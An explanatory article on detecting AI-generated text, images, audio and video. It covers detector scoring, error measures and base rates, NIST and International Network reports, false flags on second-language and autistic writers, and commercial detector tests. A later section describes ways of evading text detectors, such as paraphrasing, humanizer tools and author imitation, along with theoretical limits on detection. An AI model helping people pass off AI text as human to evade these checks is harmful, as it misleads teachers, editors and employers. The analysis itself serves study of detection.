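# Detecting AI-generated text, images, audio and video

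## What detectors do and what it means for one to be reliable

AI content detection is the attempt to determine whether a person or an AI system made a given text, image, sound recording or video. Teachers run detection software on student essays, broadcasters on footage from strangers, and social media companies on uploads. The most disputed tools are post-hoc detectors, which work from the content itself and need no mark or record from its maker. The AI system that produced an item is called its generator. The person checking an item usually does not know which generator, if any, produced it.

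*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual design of a post-hoc detector. Software gives each item a score, typically between 0 and 1, that rises with the likelihood of AI origin, and classifies anything above a chosen threshold as AI-generated. The score can draw on many kinds of evidence. In a photograph, the evidence may be shadows that do not fit the lighting, or the absence of the faint noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves. In text, it is often perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words, which tends to be lower for AI text. Some developers write the scoring formula by hand, and others train a neural network on labelled examples.

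Whoever sells or runs the tool chooses the threshold. Raising it wrongly flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text, and lowering it does the reverse, so both error rates depend on the setting. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that AI made the item, because scores can be miscalibrated, as NIST warned.

### Tools that look for a provenance signal

Several products that the press calls AI detectors look instead for a provenance signal, which is a watermark, signed metadata or a stored record that shows where content came from. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) compared five tools that were current in summer 2026. The tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok search mainly for marks that each company's own products leave. The fifth, Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, measures statistical traces in the picture and gives each frame a score and the whole video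 a probability. It should in principle work on any generator's output, but the EBU had mixed results with the demo.

A watermark is strong evidence of an image's origin when a tool finds it. When a tool finds none, the image may be authentic, it may come from another company's generator, or someone may have damaged the mark. In *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (7 July 2026), Meta wrote that pictures from its new image generator carry an invisible watermark, Content Seal, which survives cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots. Meta also previewed a tool that checks for this watermark.

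Three days later, the Reuters journalists Vyas and Davis (2026) reported a test of 40 Muse Image pictures in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*. The tool verified all 40 originals but failed to verify 22 of them (55%) after they were cropped to roughly one-third to one-half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. The test was small and covered only one kind of edit, but people often crop pictures before reposting them, and anyone who took "no watermark" to mean "not AI" would have been wrong about most of the cropped pictures. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, told Vyas and Davis that watermarks are still worthwhile because catching even 90% of cases is a great improvement on catching none.

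Meta's tool checks only for the watermark, so the Reuters result doesn't apply to post-hoc detectors. From here on, "detector" means a post-hoc detector.

### Measuring the errors

A detector can miss an AI item or flag an authentic one, and the two mistakes rarely cost the same. A missed essay lets one student cheat. A false flag accuses a student who did nothing. The standard measures treat these errors in different ways:

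- The false positive rate is the share of human-made or authentic items that the detector flags as AI-generated.
- The detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate, is the share of AI-generated items that it catches.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on AI items and the accuracy on authentic items. A detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones has a balanced accuracy of (95 + 99) / 2 = 97%.
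- The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. Guessing gives 50%.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random AI item scores higher than a random authentic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

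Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, depends heavily on the mix of AI and human items in the test. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, assembled 1,503 AI-written summaries and 180 human ones for the third round of a contest between text detectors. A program that called everything AI-generated would have scored 89% accuracy on that set while getting every human summary wrong. Its balanced accuracy would have been 50%. The pilot's main measure was AUROC, which does not depend on the mix.

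AUROC, balanced accuracy and the equal error rate share a weakness, which is that they can be identical for two detectors that make different kinds of errors. Suppose detector A gives 5% of human essays higher scores than any AI essay, and detector B gives 5% of AI essays lower scores than any human essay. Both rank the remaining essays perfectly.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
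| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Equal error rate | 5% | 5% |
| Best balanced accuracy | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Detection rate when the false positive rate may not exceed 1% | 0% | 95% |

A school that could tolerate one false accusation per hundred honest essays could use B but not A, because any threshold low enough for A to catch a single AI essay also flags 5% of the honest ones. NIST reported that experts in the field raise the same objection to accuracy and AUROC, which balance the two errors against each other even though calling human work AI-generated can severely harm the person accused. Some researchers therefore fix the false positive rate at a low level, such as 0.01%, and report the detection rate at that level.

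A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the scores make sense to a user. If every human text scored 0.001 and every AI text 0.002, AUROC would be a perfect 1, but a user who set the threshold at 0.5 would catch no AI text. Iyer and colleagues therefore added the Brier score, the average squared gap between the detector's score and the truth (1 for AI, 0 for human). One entry in their first round scored nearly every summary, human or AI, as zero, so it got the worst possible Brier score on the summaries by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model.

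### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

Someone whose work a detector has flagged also needs to know the chance that the flag is right. That chance depends on the base rate, the share of checked items that are AI-generated. Suppose a university runs a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate on 10,000 essays.

| Base rate | AI essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false | Accuracy |
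|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 9% | 98.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 99 | 51% | 99.0% |

With a 1% base rate, the detector flags 194 essays, 99 of which were written by honest students. The detector is the same in all three rows, but as the base rate falls, there are more honest essays for it to flag wrongly and fewer AI essays for it to catch. Accuracy rises even as the flags become less trustworthy, and in the bottom row a program that never flagged anything would be slightly more accurate (99.00% against 98.96%).

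In symbols, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are false is

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*].

To hold that share to one in twenty at a 1% base rate, with the detection rate still at 95%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one honest essay in 2,000. The top row of the table applies to balanced test sets, such as several of the image datasets that NIST lists, which hold equal or nearly equal numbers of real and fake pictures. The rows near the bottom apply to a class in which few students cheat.

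Showing that a false positive rate is that low requires testing the detector on many human texts. A detector that flagged none of the pilot's 180 human summaries could still have a true rate of about 1.7%, because a detector with that rate would flag none of 180 human texts about one time in twenty. By the same reasoning, supporting a claim of 0.05% requires about 6,000 human texts with no false flags.

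### Work with more than one author

All of this arithmetic assumes that each item is either AI-generated or not. NIST's definition of synthetic content, taken from a 2023 US executive order, covers information "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI". Whether an altered item counts as synthetic therefore depends on how "significantly" is interpreted.

If a student writes an essay and has an AI system correct the phrasing, a detector that flags the essay may have picked up real traces of AI. Whether the flag is a false positive depends on the school's rule about AI editing. If a person instead rewrites an AI draft, the ideas and structure came from the generator, but the detector can only examine the wording, which may now be human. Leaving that essay unflagged is a miss if the rule concerns who did the thinking, but correct if it concerns who wrote the sentences.

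When someone removes an object from a photograph and AI fills the gap, nearly all of the picture still comes from the camera. NIST acknowledged that whether such a change is substantial may be subjective. The size of the altered area is a poor guide, since removing a litter bin and removing a gun can change the same number of pixels. A tool that marked the altered region would help more than one that gave a single verdict on the whole image, and NIST listed marking altered regions as a subject for further research. Some text detectors already score individual sentences.

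The choice of definition can change the error rates substantially. If 500 of the 9,900 human essays in the 1% row of the table had AI corrections, and the detector flagged a fifth of those 500 (figures invented for illustration), it would flag 289 essays in total: 95 by AI, 100 by humans with AI corrections, and 94 with no AI involvement. If the university forbids only AI-written essays, two-thirds of the flags are wrong. If it forbids any use of AI, one-third are wrong, but the detection rate drops from 95% to 33% because the detector missed 400 of the corrected essays.

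To keep their labels clean, Iyer and colleagues excluded text that people write together with AI, including rephrasing and grammar correction. Their pilot results therefore don't cover a very common way of using these systems.

### What NIST and the International Network asked for

Government bodies took up these problems together in November 2024, when they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network began with ten members and the United States as its first chair, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). It announced a joint research agenda on synthetic content and more than $11 million in research funding from governments and foundations. NIST released the final version of its own report on the subject, AI 100-4, for the launch.

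The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published its *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025) in July 2025, with Australia and Canada leading the work. The agenda is not binding on members. It lists Australia, Canada, France, the European Commission, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom as supporters, but not the United States.

Both bodies saw problems with existing content-based detection. The Network reported criticism that such methods are reactive, inaccurate and unreliable in many real uses, such as when a teacher has to decide whether a student's text is AI-generated. It considered many detection tools better suited to analysts and experts, partly because people find probabilities hard to interpret. NIST noted that generators improve as soon as a new detection method appears, and that detectors often do well only on output from generators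 represented in their training data. The accuracy figures it collected for detecting synthetic audio ranged from 50% to well above 90%, depending on the method and the test data.

Given that spread, the choice of test data matters a great deal. NIST wanted test sets to resemble the material a detector will meet in use, with the same subjects, languages, lengths, compression and background noise. It also wanted them to include deliberate attempts at evasion and output from generators the detector was not trained on. The Network found a lack of systematic, realistic and standardised evaluations, and asked how researchers could build benchmarks closer to real-world AI content. It also asked, without answering, how much AI modification makes a real item AI-generated.

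Both bodies found that languages other than English are less well covered. Developers have built most text detectors for English, and most research on synthetic voices concerns English speech, so a school that teaches in Swahili can learn little from the published error rates. Even in English, both bodies cited evidence that detectors flag second-language writers more often, and the Network called for research to reduce systematic false positives.

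NIST has since published one set of detection results, from the text pilot it opened in April 2024. Eleven teams entered detectors in the first round, which used 104 short summaries of news articles, 40 written by people and 64 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Iyer and colleagues reported AUROC values from about 0.34, which is worse than guessing, to 1.0. Detectors improved over the three rounds, though some generators could still deceive most of them. Both OpenAI models are now several generations old, and news summaries differ greatly from student essays. When the pilot fixed a false positive rate, it used 10%, which is a thousand times the 0.01% in NIST's own example and far too high for accusing anyone.

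A second text contest is under way. According to the plan on NIST's *GenAI* site, detectors must score how likely each text is to be AI-generated and predict what share of the public would believe its main message. NIST scheduled a dry run for September and October 2026 but had not yet set dates for the main phases. Awad and Iyer had planned a 2025 pilot for image detectors, but in late October 2026 NIST still listed its image and audio detection challenges as upcoming. In its first joint testing exercise, completed before the 2024 launch, the Network tested a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but no detectors.

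## Human writing mistaken for AI writing

Many text detectors measure how predictable the wording is, and many people write predictable prose. That is a likely reason why detectors falsely flag second-language writers more often than other writers, a problem noted by NIST and the International Network.

### How text detectors work

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. The simplest detectors run a finished text through such a model and look up the probabilities of the words the writer chose. Perplexity combines these into one number. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

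perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A perplexity of 4 means that the words were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from four equally likely options.

Text generators favour probable words, so their output tends to have low perplexity, but predictable human writing also scores low. For example, a model given the word "Education" might assign the other four words of "Education is very important today" probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8 (all figures here are invented). Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. For "Education ruined my uncle's handwriting", the probabilities might be 1/10,000, 1/10, 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, giving a perplexity of 1,000. A detector that flagged everything below 50 would flag the first sentence, whoever wrote it. One predictable sentence matters little in a whole essay, but an essay built from stock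 phrases is predictable throughout.

Raw perplexity also depends on the subject. An AI-written story about an uncle's handwriting contains improbable words because the prompt asked for them. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, two freely available detectors, correct for this by comparing probabilities:

- Fast-DetectGPT takes the log-probability of the actual text, subtracts the average for alternative words that the model itself proposes at the same positions, and divides by the spread of those alternatives. AI text tends to land further above the average than human text does.
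- Binoculars uses two similar language models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a baseline, which is how poorly that model predicts the other model's choices at each point. A low ratio counts as evidence of AI.

Classifiers are neural networks that developers train on texts labelled "human" or "AI". The developers don't specify which features the network should use, so it may learn to rely on a style that happens to be common in the AI examples. OpenAI released an early classifier of this kind in 2019 to detect text generated by its GPT-2 model.

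Commercial products use both approaches. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three of them in mid-2026, GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies across a text, while Originality.ai and Pangram are trained classifiers. Pangram's developers also repeatedly retrain it on human texts that it tends to flag. However, *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained classifiers largely respond to how typical the wording is, much as probability-based detectors do, and that the resulting bias is hard to remove because the verdict depends on typicality.

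### Second-language writers

People writing carefully in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and fewer kinds of sentence, as HEPI, a British higher-education think tank, points out in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*. In March 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested how this affects detectors. They ran two sets of human essays through seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and one from OpenAI. One set held 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The other held 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old.

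On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the eighth-grade essays as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

The team then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged as AI-written fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. In the opposite test, ChatGPT simplified the eighth-graders' vocabulary, and the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. Pangram, whose detector was not in the study, objected that the team had counted AI-modified text as human. That objection weakens the second test, since the detectors may have picked up real traces of ChatGPT, but it does not explain why AI rewriting made the TOEFL essays less likely to be flagged.

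The comparison between the two groups is less secure, because the essays differed in the writers' ages and the tasks as well as in native language. Liang (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, a dissertation that reprints the study, also notes that the samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, already an old model in 2023. Several tools of that period soon disappeared. The Markup's *AI Detection Tools Falsely Accuse International Students of Cheating* (2023) reported that OpenAI shut down its AI detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy, and that the education non-profits Quill.org and CommonLit withdrew AI Writing Check, one of the seven tools Liang and colleagues had tested.

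Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check student work, kept its detector and published a reply, *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*. In it, Adamson, a scientist at the company, noted that the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words, while Turnitin's tool requires at least 300. Adamson sampled up to 2,000 short texts (150 to 300 words) and up to 2,000 longer ones from each of two groups, native and non-native writers. For texts of 300 words or more, the two groups' false positive rates did not differ significantly, and both were slightly above the company's 1% target. For shorter texts, the gap was larger and the rates significantly exceeded the target.

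Adamson's result supports setting a minimum length, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias in long texts. With 2,000 texts per group and error rates near 1%, a statistical test would usually miss a gap of half a percentage point, which could mean 50% more false accusations for one group. Most of the texts by non-native writers were also short persuasive or informative school tasks, because Adamson could not find comparable public collections of full-length university work.

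GPTZero has reported an even better result for version 5.0 of its detector, which flagged none of 914 essays by English learners, none of 8,984 by other students, and none of the texts of 300 words or more in five further collections of learner writing. The company ran this test itself, and zero flags among 914 essays is still compatible with a true false positive rate of about 0.3%, but that is far below 61%.

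Researchers outside the companies continue to find differences between groups of writers in other detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) used ICNALE, a collection of Asian learners' English that also appears in the Turnitin and GPTZero tests, and found that English proficiency and language environment consistently affected detectors' accuracy. The effects of gender and academic field depended on the detector. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites work by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems flagged essays by learners of English more often. It also suggests that part of the gap may come from the conditions under which a group usually writes, such as exams that reward a fixed structure, rather than the group itself. If so, native speakers who write to a template would face some of the same risk of being flagged.

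### The same document before and after editing

Comparing versions of the same document avoids the differences between groups of writers. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) obtained 135,389 documents by non-native writers from Wordvice, an English-editing company, each paired with a version revised by a native-speaking editor. About 53% of the orders were for academic editing and 38% for admissions material, with some business writing and TOEFL practice. The company barred editors from rewriting with AI but let them use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors.

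The team ran both versions through 13 public detectors, and measured false positives on the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. Some of the results were:

| Detector | Type | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | word predictability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI, 2019) | classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
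| Fast-DetectGPT | probability comparison | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | probability comparison | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The same edits made Fast-DetectGPT flag more documents and MAGE flag fewer. Scores generally shifted more in documents that were edited more. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes for any detector. The paper also reports inconsistent effect sizes. MAGE's drop in false positives on the older documents is 9.1 percentage points in one table and 13.0 in another, though the direction of the effect is the same throughout for both MAGE and Fast-DetectGPT.

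Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes text more predictable, which would raise the scores of detectors that measure predictability. This can be consistent with Liang and colleagues' finding that making essays sound more native lowered the flag rate, because the edits were different. ChatGPT replaced plain words with rarer ones, while a human editor mostly fixes errors and awkward phrasing, and an error is often an improbable word. Second-language writing can therefore be more predictable than native writing in its vocabulary but less predictable in its grammar, and a detector's response may depend on which effect is stronger in a given text.

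Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.5 without tuning it, so a false positive rate of 100% may mean only that 0.5 was a useless threshold for that detector. Binoculars had a rate of 0.0%, but a detector that never flagged anything would have had the same rate, and the study included no AI text to test whether Binoculars could detect it. The study tested no commercial detectors. It also had no comparison group of native writers, so it cannot show whether non-native writers are falsely flagged more often. One of the three authors, Jeong, works for Wordvice.

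### Autistic writers

Autistic students and academics have reported false accusations too, and some suspect their formal or repetitive style is the cause. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested this idea on 59,947 Reddit posts. They took one group from 13 forums for autistic people and the other from 12 general forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice, with at most one post per user. They ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on every post.

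The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the other posts. After adjustment for length, perplexity and several other features, the odds of a flag were about 25% higher for the autism-forum posts. Because those posts were shorter on average, and short posts drew more flags, a second test used 33,216 longer posts, each cut to exactly 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7% of the autism-forum posts and 1.2% of the others, with odds 50% higher for the autism forums.

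The difference is statistically significant but amounts to four or five extra flags per thousand posts. Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic from the forum each person posted in, which mislabels some people in both groups, and they could not fully match the topics. Some posts date from after 2020, so a few of the flags may have been correct. Predictability does not seem to explain the difference, because perplexity was about the same in both groups, if anything slightly higher in the autism forums. It is not known whether current commercial detectors show this gap. The nearest evidence is GPTZero's own test, which found no false flags among 1,172 essays by students with all kinds of disabilities.

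### Commercial detectors do much better

The best independent evidence in favour of detectors comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025). The two University of Chicago economists collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, taken from news, blogs, Amazon reviews, restaurant reviews, résumés and novels. They had four language models write a counterpart to each passage, then tested Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector.

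Jabarian and Imas's main proposal is the "policy cap", a limit on the false positive rate, say 0.5%, that an institution sets in advance. The institution then compares detectors by how much AI text they miss within that limit. Jabarian and Imas also put the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to sound human. The ranges in the table cover different generators, and those in the last column also cover different genres.

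| Detector | Human passages flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | AI passages missed under a 0.5% cap | AI passages missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 0.1–0.4% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 1–23% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 100% | 26–77% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | over 99% | 15–95% |

GPTZero missed 100% of the AI passages under the stricter cap on false positives, even though it wrongly flagged few human passages. It flagged about 0.7% of human passages whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9, because it gave those passages very high scores. Any threshold strict enough to clear them also cleared all the AI passages. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed only 0.2% to 2.9% of the AI passages.

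Pangram's record is strong, but it has limits. Zero flags among 1,992 passages is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.15%. That is three times the rate needed to keep false flags to one in twenty flags in a class where 1% of essays are AI-written. Pangram also flagged 2.5% of the human-written restaurant reviews under 50 words. Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds on the same passages they used for scoring, whereas a school has to set its threshold before the essays arrive. Above all, they included no student essays and did not compare native with non-native writers, so their results can't settle the dispute over bias.

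Their figure for RoBERTa is hard to reconcile with the Reddit study. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 95% of their human passages and 93% of the original documents in Park and colleagues' study, but under 2% of the Reddit posts, with a threshold of 0.5 each time. Differences in genre are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The teams may have used different versions of the detector or processed its output differently, so any general error rate for it may be unreliable.

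Epoch AI repeated the comparison of the three commercial products using text from newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Its human sample was 495 pre-2022 passages of about 500 words each, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages, a false positive rate of nearly 10% for fiction. Each detector missed at most 2 of 297 passages that the models wrote from a simple prompt, but missed between 10% and 18% when the models imitated a particular author.

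The low false positive rates of 2025 held up for two of the products on a new set of human writers. But these were successful authors whose texts were comfortably long, and they are probably very different from an anxious student writing in a second language.

### What a false flag costs

Even rare false positives can seriously harm writers. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports on Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience. She sent a prospective client a writing sample she had written without AI, and the client replied that several detectors had flagged it. The client hired someone else and told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw was paid for the samples but believes she lost the larger job because of the flags. The Authors Guild warned that an author can lose a publishing contract and their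 reputation because of a false positive.

Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey relies on self-reports, and the accusations could have come from teachers' hunches as well as from software.

A writer accused on the basis of an AI detector's score has little evidence to dispute. A plagiarism checker shows the source that a passage matches, so anyone can compare the two. An AI detector, as Chambers and Kelley point out, gives a score without such evidence. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told Wright (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust AI Detection Tools?*, that the product combines hundreds of weak signals. Jon Gillham, who runs Originality.ai, called his own detector "a little bit of a black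 box". A student can hardly rebut a detector's result point by point if its developers cannot fully explain it.

Detectors that rely on predictability may also flag published work because a language model was trained on it. In late 2022 the science writer Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector rated one of them as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a language model's training data tends to be unusually predictable to the model. This is a plausible explanation for Shane's result, though nobody has confirmed it. Developers seem able to limit the problem, since GPTZero uses perplexity but flagged none of the 495 published passages in Epoch AI's test.

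A second detector's agreement with the first is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can make the same mistake. All seven detectors in the 2023 study wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. When Chambers and Kelley briefly tried another free detector, its scores matched those of OpenAI's detector to two decimal places, so it may have been running the same model. The several flags on McGraw's sample could likewise reflect a single shared weakness.

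Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, thinks certain detectors could help editors with the flood of AI submissions if they check the findings. He thinks editors should reject a suspicious submission without accusing the writer. That would protect the writer's reputation, but a writer who lost a job to a false flag would still lose the income. McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose, hoping the inconsistency will show that a person wrote the text.

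## Rewritten AI text and the limits of text detection

Many tests of detectors use unaltered AI text, but people often change the text before anyone checks it, either to avoid detection or to improve it. They may swap words for synonyms, have software paraphrase whole paragraphs, or rewrite a draft by hand. These changes keep roughly the same meaning but alter the wording, which is all a post-hoc text detector can analyze.

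### Why rewording weakens detectors

A detector that relies on word statistics treats a long run of probable words as a sign of AI text. In the invented example, "Education is very important today" had a perplexity of 4. Replacing "important", which had a probability of 1/2, with "consequential", at 1/512, lowers the product of the probabilities from 1/256 to 1/65,536 and raises the perplexity to 16, even if the other probabilities stay the same. One such change has little effect on the perplexity of a whole essay, but paraphrasing changes words throughout.

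Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, measured how paraphrasing affected the detectors of the time. They trained a language model to paraphrase whole paragraphs and ran each AI passage through it once. They set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human texts. On passages by GPT-2, the heaviest rewording cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT, from 70.3% to 4.6%. GPTZero's rate fell from 13.9% to 1.2%, and that of OpenAI's 2023 classifier from 21.6% to 14.8%. By an automatic measure of similarity, 94% of these paraphrases were as close in meaning to the original as a typical human paraphrase.

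These results are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the detectors performed poorly even on text that hadn't been rewritten. At that threshold, DetectGPT caught none of the passages GPT-3.5 wrote from Wikipedia prompts. GPTZero has since improved greatly and caught nearly all the plainly prompted AI text in Epoch AI's 2026 test.

### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the company that runs a generator saves all its output. When someone submits a text for checking, the company searches its store for the closest match and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Paraphrasing preserves most of the content, so a reworded passage should still resemble its source. The method relies on the company's records, which makes it a provenance signal.

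The team tested the idea on two stores of 15 million AI passages each, again allowing 1% false positives. The search caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figure was 90.0% with only a million stored passages, so the search becomes less accurate as the store grows. This matters because a popular service can produce millions of outputs a day. The search also needs about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) to work well. With 20, it caught less than a quarter of the paraphrases.

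For this method to work, every major provider would have to keep its users' outputs and let outsiders search them, which creates a privacy risk even if the search returns only yes or no. The method also can't cover open models, which people can run on their own computers without anyone else having a record of the output. Storage is probably not the main obstacle, since Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT would need only about five terabytes a month.

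Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found two further weaknesses in detectors that search a store of a model's past outputs for a close match. Five rounds of paraphrasing cut the search's accuracy from 100% to below 60%. They also showed that if someone asks the provider's model to paraphrase a student's essay, the search will flag the student's original because the store now contains a close match. A date on the stored copy would clear the student only if the student could prove that the essay came first.

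### An upper limit on any detector

Sadasivan and colleagues then argued that the problem goes deeper than the weaknesses of particular detectors. Their argument runs as follows:

1. One probability distribution describes human writing and another describes AI writing. Each gives every possible passage a probability.
2. A detector with a fixed threshold divides all possible passages into those it flags and those it does not. Its detection rate is the probability that an AI passage falls in the flagged set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a human passage does.
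3. These two rates can differ by no more than the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of passages. The detection rate is therefore at most the false positive rate plus TV.
4. Better language models imitate human writing more closely, so TV shrinks as models improve.
5. Reliable detection therefore becomes harder, and impossible if TV reaches zero.

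Total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the distributions of AI and human text are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If 20% of AI essays and 10% of human essays contained a certain phrase, TV would be at least 0.1, and higher if some other feature separated them better.

The limit on the detection rate also limits AUROC, which is the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate. If the detection rate could always equal the false positive rate plus TV, the area would be 1/2 + TV. But no detection rate can exceed 1, and this removes a triangle with an area of TV²/2. So

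AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. For TV = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. The limits are harsher for anyone who can tolerate only a few false accusations:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The bound is a theorem, so the dispute is about whether the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text shrinks as language models improve. Nobody can calculate TV for real text because there are too many possible passages. Sadasivan and colleagues instead sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in human and AI text. The estimated TV fell as the GPT-2 models got larger. But merging thousands of words into five groups hides most of the differences between texts,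 so the true TV could be much higher.

AI text written from a simple prompt is still detectable, even when it comes from newer models. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram made no errors on such text or on human text. That would be practically impossible unless the total variation distance (TV) between the two was close to 1. One likely reason is that developers train chat models to be helpful assistants, whose usual style need not match how most people write.

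However, a user can ask for a different style. When the models imitated particular authors, Pangram missed 1 of 99 fiction passages but 25 of 99 scientific ones. It missed 16 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33 imitations of scientists. These misses are consistent with a smaller TV but don't prove it, because a better detector might have caught the same passages.

The theorem also doesn't rule out the stored-output search. Krishna and colleagues argued that it doesn't apply to their method, because the search doesn't depend on the quality of the writing. In the theorem's terms, once a provider has stored everything its model has written, the AI distribution consists of those passages. People almost never write the same passages by chance, so TV is close to 1 before any paraphrasing.

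### How more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that even a tiny difference between human and AI writing becomes detectable with enough text. TV increases as more independent passages from the same source are considered together, and it approaches 1. The number of passages needed for a given AUROC is roughly proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples the number needed. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, also considered the impossibility argument too pessimistic because it ignores the length and number of texts.

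Suppose, for example, that a fair coin stands for a human writer and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time stands for AI. TV for a single toss is 0.1. The best detector counts heads, and its AUROC is the chance that the biased coin shows more heads than the fair one, with ties counting half. After one toss each, the biased coin shows more heads with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the two tie with probability 0.50. The AUROC is therefore 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, which is below the limit of 0.595.

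| Tosses | AUROC | Biased coins caught with at most 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 31% |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | over 99.9% |

Chakraborty and colleagues found the same pattern in real text. The AUROC of a simple classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. The theory is sound, but several things limit its use on a text like a student's essay.

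Unlike coin tosses, the words in a text depend on one another, partly because a writer's choice of topic and tone settles many of them in advance. Chakraborty and colleagues proved a version of their theorem for dependent text, and it requires more text as the dependence gets stronger. If the coin tosses came in runs of ten identical results, 1,000 tosses would give only as much information as 100 independent ones, and AUROC would drop back to 0.92.

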